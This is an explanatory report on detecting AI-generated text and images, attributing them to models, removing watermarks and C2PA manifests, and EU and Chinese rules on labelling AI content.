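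Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that the number of samples needed to detect machine-generated text grows as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text. Halving that distance therefore requires about four times as many samples. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. A second independent passage would normally help less. If the scores followed bell curves, it would raise the AUROC only to about 0.81. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extra passages help than of how much they help.

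A teacher with a single essay cannot ask for 400 independent ones. But an essay contains hundreds of word choices, so the distance between the distributions of human and model writing can be large for whole essays even if it is tiny for single words. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that the two results are therefore compatible, since one concerns what happens as the distributions move closer together and the other concerns what more evidence can do with the remaining distance.

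### Where the traces come from

Many image generators build a picture on a small grid and then enlarge it. In Stable Diffusion, each grid position corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 pixels. In a simpler case, a program might repeat each value in a row, so that 10, 14, 11 becomes 10, 10, 14, 14, 11, 11, and then smooth the row slightly. Neighbours that came from the same value remain more alike than neighbours that came from different values, and this pattern repeats every two pixels. A repeating pattern appears in the picture's frequency spectrum as unusual strength at particular frequencies.

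Around 2020, researchers found such errors in the spectra of pictures from generative adversarial networks, an earlier type of image generator. Later detectors compared neighbouring pixels directly and found traces of enlargement in diffusion pictures too. No single cue works well on the newest generators. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built a detector with one part for local texture and colour and another for the frequency spectrum. On pictures from 26 recent generators, the first part alone was right 80.9% of the time and the second 70.6%, but together they reached 88.5%.

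Much of the evidence that a model made an image is in very fine detail. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) extracts noise patterns specific to each generator from the lowest binary digits of the pixels. The first reversible marks overwrote those digits, but exact restoration recovers them, including the generator's noise pattern.

Text can still show that a model wrote it, partly through its choice of words. A detector can use a language model to measure the probability and rank of each token. AI text tends to use tokens near the top of the ranking, whereas a person may choose a less probable word, such as "spiteful" in "the weather was cold and spiteful". Some detectors also change a few words and measure how much less probable the text becomes. *AEyeDE* (2026) explains that the drop tends to be larger for AI text because the model's original words were more often the most probable choices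 in context.

A reader could notice other traces. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked language models to judge who wrote a text and explain why. Their explanations included hedged claims and openly stated morals as signs of AI, and precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas.

### Detecting unmarked text

Desai and colleagues tested how well ten language models could detect AI-generated text in 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. The models had no special training for the task and no internet access. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector. Carbon wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 English texts written by people, and Pangram flagged none. With so few errors, the true rates are uncertain, and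 Carbon's could be as high as about 0.06%. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram.

In a sample of 860 documents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified AI prose in 96.5% of texts written entirely by AI, but in only 81.2% of human texts that an AI had rewritten or polished. Some of those edits changed only about 2% of the words, so labelling those texts "human" was not unreasonable.

Other studies support the low false-positive rate but show that detection is much weaker on some kinds of text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI text should be almost absent. It caught 70.8% of AI texts in languages other than English. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram caught only 32.4% of AI-written mathematical proofs. This may be because notation and convention leave fewer choices in how to write a proof.

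Detectors can also fail suddenly when a new model arrives. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. A detector typically caught 99.9% of the rewrites from a version it had trained on.

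For 18 of the 20 model versions tested, detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% of rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the first openly available model in Meta's Muse family. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors. Detectors trained on newer versions can also miss older ones, as those trained on OpenAI's latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites.

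Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways of covering all 23 versions. Running 23 detectors side by side caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because the false alarms added up. A single detector for all versions wrongly flagged 0.8% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Pangram 3.3.2 wrongly flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

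Rewriting tools can hide AI text from commercial detectors, and AI editing can make a person's work look machine-made. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that after light AI editing of human-written abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38–49%, depending on their publication date. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), detectors with thresholds set for 1% false positives flagged up to 20% of human texts after paraphrasing. A flag on such a text may correctly show that software reworded it, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the original.

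### Detecting unmarked pictures

The evidence for pictures is less consistent. Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 AI pictures from generators released in 2025 and 2026, including GPT-Image-2, Midjourney V7 and Nano Banana Pro, and the same number of real pictures on matching subjects. They saved all the pictures in the same format so that detectors could not tell them apart by file type. Most of the 15 detectors they tried did little better than chance, and three caught at most 0.2% of the AI pictures.

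Retraining on 12,660 of the new pictures raised the accuracy of an older detector, AIDE, from 49.7% to 87.1%, and Ding and colleagues' own detector reached 88.5%. However, its errors increased on two collections from other researchers.

| Test pictures | AI pictures caught | Real pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AIGI-26 | 87.3% | 10.3% |
| DailyBench | 65.3% | 25.7% |
| Treasure-37 | 84.0% | 47.4% |

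Even the lowest of these false-positive rates is far too high to justify accusing anyone. Blurring also weakened the detector. A blur with a radius of about one pixel cut its accuracy to about 60%, and doubling the radius reduced it almost to chance. The detector is a very small network, and larger ones may do better, but blurring removes the fine detail that many image detectors rely on.

Detection results for the same generator can vary widely. In Ding and colleagues' test, GPT-Image-1.5 was the easiest of the 26 generators to detect, with a near-perfect score. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), none of the 12 detectors listed was right more than 77.5% of the time on GPT-Image-1.5, although the best reached almost 100% on early versions of Stable Diffusion. The difference is probably because Ding and colleagues' detector was trained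 on examples from GPT-Image-1.5, while the other study excluded all its test generators from its training data.

Some systems do much better. *SSAFE* (2026) presents a detector that wrongly flagged 1.7% of real photographs, many from recent smartphones, and caught 94.2% of pictures from GPT-Image-1. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that its developers keep updating. It was at least 99% accurate on 18 of 21 generators and 90.9% accurate on heavily recompressed pictures from Facebook. But the 21 generators include many older ones, such as the DALL-E family and Imagen 3, so this test is easier than AIGI-26.

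### Naming the model

A trace can sometimes also identify which company's model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models to name the author without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for 35% of texts from the other eight companies.

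Some of the Claude texts probably carried Anthropic's watermark, but the models doing the identifying had no key to detect it. They cited stylistic habits in their answers. GPT models hedge and write aphorisms, Claude tends towards dry wit and puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini uses many adjectives and mixes curly with straight quotation marks. Removing a watermark would leave these habits in place unless the remover also rewrote the text.

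The exact version was much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 identified it for 64% of texts from three older models, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Its training data probably included plenty of text from the older models and little or none from the new ones.

The method can also attribute text to the wrong company. The three strongest models attributed at least 89% of texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that Chinese developers trained models on Claude's outputs. This practice, called distillation, can pass one model's style to another.

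*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) describes a small network trained to recognise generators from patches of a picture. It identified the right source for 98.9% of pictures in a collection with 25 possible sources, and for 95.0% in another with 27. The paper's experiments showed that the network relied on faint local patterns that act as a fingerprint of the generator.

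Those figures assume that the true source is on the list. In *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (2025), an existing method was right 93.8% of the time on generators it had trained on, but its AUC was only 0.61 when the test also included unfamiliar ones. The paper's own method reached an AUC of 0.95 in one such test. An investigator normally can't be sure that a picture came from a known generator, so a method must be able to answer "none of these".

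### A generator trace compared with a watermark

Detecting a generator trace requires no key and no help from the provider. A trace can therefore be used to identify output from open models that never had a mark, from providers that refuse to add one, and from systems older than watermarking. But it cannot carry a payload, so it cannot identify the user who requested a picture.

The greatest weakness of a trace as evidence is that its false-positive rate cannot be calculated from the design of the system. With a green-list watermark, the key is unrelated to unmarked text, so each token has a known chance of being green, whoever wrote it, and the false-positive rate follows from that chance. The developer of a trace detector has to test it on human texts and count the errors, and the result holds only for similar texts. Even zero errors in 30,000 texts would show only that the rate is probably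 below 0.01%.

Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, and cites a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors had treated predictable wording, which people often use when writing in a second language, as a sign of AI. Another group later built detectors for graduate admissions tests and found no such disadvantage for non-native speakers, so the bias is avoidable when the developer knows whose writing the detector will be used on.

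A detector's accuracy also depends on where the developer sets the threshold. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) raised an existing detector's accuracy from 91.4% to 96.6% by recalibrating its decisions. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled pre-ChatGPT essays "AI". But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts.

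### Will the traces fade?

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that model output will become more like human text, because language models learn by imitating human text and better models imitate it more closely. They estimated the total variation distance between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that it shrank as the model grew. This is weak evidence about current systems. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which hides most differences in wording. A forger could also deliberately reduce the distance by training a model on one person's writing.

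Results for images from outside the laboratory support the same conclusion. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested several detectors on 10,866 AI images that circulated online between 2023 and 2025. Detection rates fell steadily over the period, while false-positive rates hardly changed.

But a detection rate can fall because the traces have changed, even if they are no weaker. Muse-Glimmer's rewrites escaped detectors trained only on earlier Meta models. When Nakajima and Mizuno added a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer, their group of detectors missed only 1.4%. Retraining had a similar effect on the image detectors in AIGI-26, so the traces were present in both cases.

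Better models may not keep moving towards human writing, because companies train chatbots to give answers that users like as well as to imitate text, and this can produce a recognisable house style. Detectors are also improving. On the 860-document sample, GPT-4o in 2024 correctly judged both the prose and the ideas for 27% of texts, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 91%. Every model judged the same documents, so the increase shows progress in detection, not whether newer models leave stronger or weaker traces.

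A generator that stays hard to detect even after detectors have trained on its output would be a better sign that the traces are fading. ERNIE-Image and SANA-1.5 came closest to this in AIGI-26. Ding and colleagues' detector scored lowest on these two generators, even though its training data included images from both. But a rival detector did better on SANA-1.5, so at least some of the difficulty came from Ding and colleagues' detector.

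## Which provenance marks are meant to come off, and who may take them off?

Signed metadata is the easiest provenance mark to remove. The best-known format is Content Credentials, a standard from the industry group Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how a program records a file's origin and history in a *manifest*, which is digitally signed so that readers can detect tampering. Anyone can delete the manifest without changing the picture. Owners who use a reversible watermark want to be able to remove it themselves, while AI companies want the watermarks on their output to stay on.

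### How a program attaches a manifest

When an image generator saves a picture, it can also save statements about the picture, called *assertions*, such as "an AI model made this picture". The generator computes a hash of each assertion and of the image data, collects the hashes in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key. To check the picture, a reader's software verifies the signature, computes the hashes again, and compares them with those in the claim.

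A manifest cannot contain a hash of the whole file, because writing the hash into the file would change the file. The hash instead covers every byte outside the manifest, according to the website imgkey. C2PA calls this link between the manifest and the file a *hard binding*. If someone alters a pixel or moves the manifest to another picture, the hashes no longer match. Verification also fails if someone edits an assertion to say that a camera took the picture.

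None of this prevents someone from deleting the manifest. A JPEG file stores the manifest in its own segments, separate from the compressed picture. A program can copy everything except those segments, and the new file will produce exactly the same pixels. This is exact restoration, and it requires no key. The capacity limit on reversible marks doesn't apply, because the manifest makes the file longer instead of taking up room in the picture.

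Deleting the manifest also leaves no trace in the pixels. A missing manifest is weak evidence that somebody removed one, since many pictures never had one and ordinary software can lose it. The Content Authenticity Initiative warns in *Watermarking and fingerprinting algorithms* that platforms might remove manifests because their software does not yet support the standard.

C2PA also provides an official way to remove information. Under its implementation guidance, a program should redact the particular assertion and record the redaction in a new manifest, using an *update manifest* if the picture itself has not changed. A photographer could use this to hide where a picture was taken while keeping its editing history. Readers can see that something is missing, whereas deleting the whole manifest leaves no such record.

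### Finding a deleted manifest again

Deletion matters less if there is a copy elsewhere. C2PA allows programs to store manifests in an outside repository, which also helps with formats such as plain text that have no place to embed them. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes two ways to find the stored copy:

- **Watermark:** The provider hides an identifying number in the pixels. A reader's software decodes the number and looks it up in the database.
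- **Fingerprint:** The database holds a short description computed from the picture. Unlike a hash, this fingerprint hardly changes when someone recompresses the picture. The software computes the fingerprint of the suspicious picture and searches for a close match.

A recovered manifest proves less than an attached one. If a website recompresses the picture, its bytes change and the hard binding fails, so the reader learns the history of a very similar picture but not whether somebody has altered this one. A fingerprint may also match an unrelated picture that looks similar, and a forger may be able to copy a watermark from one picture to another. Both methods stop working if the database shuts down.

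A watermark alters the pixels, so deleting the manifest no longer restores the unmarked original. A fingerprint adds nothing to the file, so everyone already has the exact original. To break the link between the picture and its database record, an outsider has to change the picture until it no longer matches, or get the database's operator to delete the record. Fingerprinting can therefore leave the original intact and still provide some resistance to stripping, but the provider has to keep a record of every picture, which may raise privacy concerns.

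### Replacing an outdated mark

An owner who wants a picture to stay marked may still need to remove a particular mark. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues give the example of an owner who wants to replace an outdated watermark without reducing the picture's quality. If the watermark contains only an identifying number, the owner can update the database record for that number and leave the picture alone. The owner has to replace the watermark if it contains the outdated information itself, or to switch to a different watermarking system.

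*TrustMark* (2023) presents a neural-network watermark for images of any resolution and a companion program, TrustMark-RM, that removes it. The remover treats the watermark as noise and uses a denoising network to estimate the original picture. PSNR was above 40 dB for marked pictures and above 48 dB for restored ones. The lowest scores for marked pictures came from highly cluttered scenes.

At 40 dB the typical error is about 2.5 levels out of 255, and at 48 dB it is about 1. Few people would see an error that small. But a restored picture could score just above 48 dB and still differ from the original in every pixel, and any difference would make it fail the hard binding of a manifest made for the original.

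The errors can also accumulate. The table shows what would happen to a picture if its owner replaced the mark repeatedly, assuming that each marking alone gave 40 dB, each approximate removal gave 48 dB, and the errors were independent.

| Marks added so far | Old marks left in | Approximate removal | Exact removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 dB | 40.0 dB | 40.0 dB |
| 2 | 37.0 dB | 39.4 dB | 40.0 dB |
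| 5 | 33.0 dB | 37.9 dB | 40.0 dB |
| 10 | 30.0 dB | 36.2 dB | 40.0 dB |

For one or two replacements, approximate removal is nearly as good as exact removal. An owner who expects many more should keep the original.

### Who needs the exact original

Tian designed difference expansion with medical and military images in mind. Voloshynovskiy and colleagues add document forensics, the authentication of artworks and remote sensing. In medicine, they worry that someone might mistake the distortion from a watermark for a real change in the picture and reach a wrong conclusion. Similarly, a program that compares two satellite images of a field for differences of one or two levels might report the watermark as a change in the crop. An archive wants exact restoration because its job is to preserve the file it received.

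A removable mark does little harm if the software rejects files that have no mark. If a hospital accepts only scans with a valid authentication code, someone who strips the code from a scan only gets it rejected. An attacker would instead want to forge a mark, so the hospital needs one that outsiders cannot create, even if they can remove it.

Social media platforms, by contrast, accept unmarked pictures, so removing the mark from an AI picture helps a forger pass it off as a photograph. Provenance marks on AI output therefore need to withstand removal by outsiders.

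It is also less clear who should count as an outsider. A copyright mark protects the picture's owner, who can reasonably decide to remove it. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2026) counts everyone likely to be exposed to AI-generated content among the beneficiaries of marking. Someone who generates a deepfake may own the file, but letting them remove the mark would defeat its purpose.

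A mark that nobody can remove may become misleading. If an illustrator paints over most of an AI sketch, a watermark in the remaining part could make the whole picture look machine-made. The illustrator has a fair reason to want the mark corrected, though a new manifest that describes both the AI sketch and the overpainting would inform viewers better than no mark.

### How far keys can separate owners from outsiders

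Outsiders can still destroy the mark even if a key prevents them from recovering the exact original. Encrypting the payload doesn't stop this, because they can damage the payload without reading it.

An owner can combine a durable watermark that resists removal by outsiders with encrypted recovery data that only the owner can use to take the mark off. Robust reversible marks such as CRMark put both the watermark and the recovery data in the pixels, though CRMark does not encrypt its recovery data by default.

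The owner could also put the recovery data in the metadata, by running an approximate remover and recording the remaining errors in a correction file. At 48 dB, an ideal compressor would need at most about 2.1 bits per colour value for this file, or 0.8 megabytes for a colour picture of one million pixels. Correcting the marked picture directly, without a remover, would take up to 3.4 bits per value, or 1.3 megabytes. The same picture takes 3 megabytes uncompressed, so keeping the original in an archive may cost little more and is certainly simpler.

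If an outsider deleted the encrypted correction file, the durable watermark would still be in the picture. The owner would need another copy of the correction file to restore the original, and even with that copy, restoration would fail if a website had recompressed the picture.

Removal programs are harder to restrict. A denoising network works directly on the picture, so anyone who has a copy of the network can use it. A provider could keep the network on its own servers and ask users to prove that they own a picture before removing the mark. But each approved request would leave the user with both the marked picture and a nearly unmarked version. Someone who collected enough of these pairs could train a new remover and use it without the provider's permission.

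### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible.

The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, a deadline which has now passed. According to the European Commission, providers do not have to mark output from before 2 August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the maximum.

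Article 50(2) applies to providers and does not prohibit users from removing marks. It deals with removal indirectly by requiring robustness, which the European Commission interprets as the ability to identify AI content after common alterations and adversarial attacks. Providers may use watermarks, metadata, fingerprints, logs or a combination, as long as the overall solution meets the requirements. The guidelines encourage, but do not require, platforms and search engines to preserve the marks.

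Some people who need unmarked files will not have to remove a mark, because the guidelines exempt their files from marking. The exemptions cover source code and the technical processing and reconstruction of medical images within medical devices. In film, game and advertising production, only the final output needs a mark, as long as intermediate versions stay within a closed workflow.

The European Commission approved the draft guidelines on 20 July 2026. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

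### The EU code of practice

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July 2026.

For images, audio, video and text in formats such as PDF, the code normally requires signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The news-industry standards body IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that meets the metadata criteria. Plain text needs only a watermark because it has no place for metadata. Very short text is exempt. Fingerprinting and logging are optional, and neither is enough alone.

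The watermark must be difficult to separate from the content, and providers must test it against removal and regeneration attacks as well as ordinary recompression. Difference expansion could hardly meet these requirements, since one recompression destroys the mark. A provider could add a reversible mark as an extra layer, as long as it did not weaken the durable one.

On removal, Bontcheva and colleagues set stricter rules for companies that sign the code than Article 50(2) sets for users:

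- When a signatory's system transforms an existing file, it must keep the metadata marks as far as this is technically feasible.
- The signatory's terms of use or documentation must prohibit customers and others from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. For open-source systems, a note about good practice is enough.
- The signatory may not sell, supply or advertise tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks.

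The first two rules allow exceptions for good-faith processing, for example when a program has to replace metadata to keep it accurate after an edit. Security audits and research are also permitted. The code does not specify whether an owner's wish for an unmarked copy is a legitimate reason.

The rule on tools covers watermarks as well as metadata, and it could cause problems for a program like TrustMark-RM, which can be used to replace an outdated mark but also to evade detection. The code does not address this case, so a signatory that wanted to offer such a remover would have to argue that its purpose was legitimate.

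Another requirement may help attackers. If the public may see a provider's AI content, the provider must normally give the public access to a detector, which attackers can use to check whether an attempt to remove a mark has worked. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage limits on the number of detector requests. They also allow providers to restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified users such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because these detectors are less reliable.

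### China's labelling rules

China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025. Four government bodies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, issued them jointly, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. China Law Translate has an unofficial English version, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*.

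The consultancy Asia Growth Partners distinguishes explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels, which are technical marks for platforms and regulators. Article 5 of the Chinese rules requires implicit labels in the file's metadata and encourages providers to add watermarks. A plain metadata label is as easy to delete as a C2PA manifest, so the rules depend more on prohibiting removal than on making it difficult.

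That prohibition, in Article 10, applies to everyone, not only AI companies. It bans malicious deletion, alteration, forgery or concealment of the required labels, and also bans supplying tools or services for these purposes. The word "malicious" presumably leaves room for honest removal, such as replacing an incorrect label.

Article 9 allows a provider to supply content without the explicit label if a user asks. The user agreement must first make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content, and the provider must keep records, including who received the content, for at least six months. The implicit label must still stay in the file.
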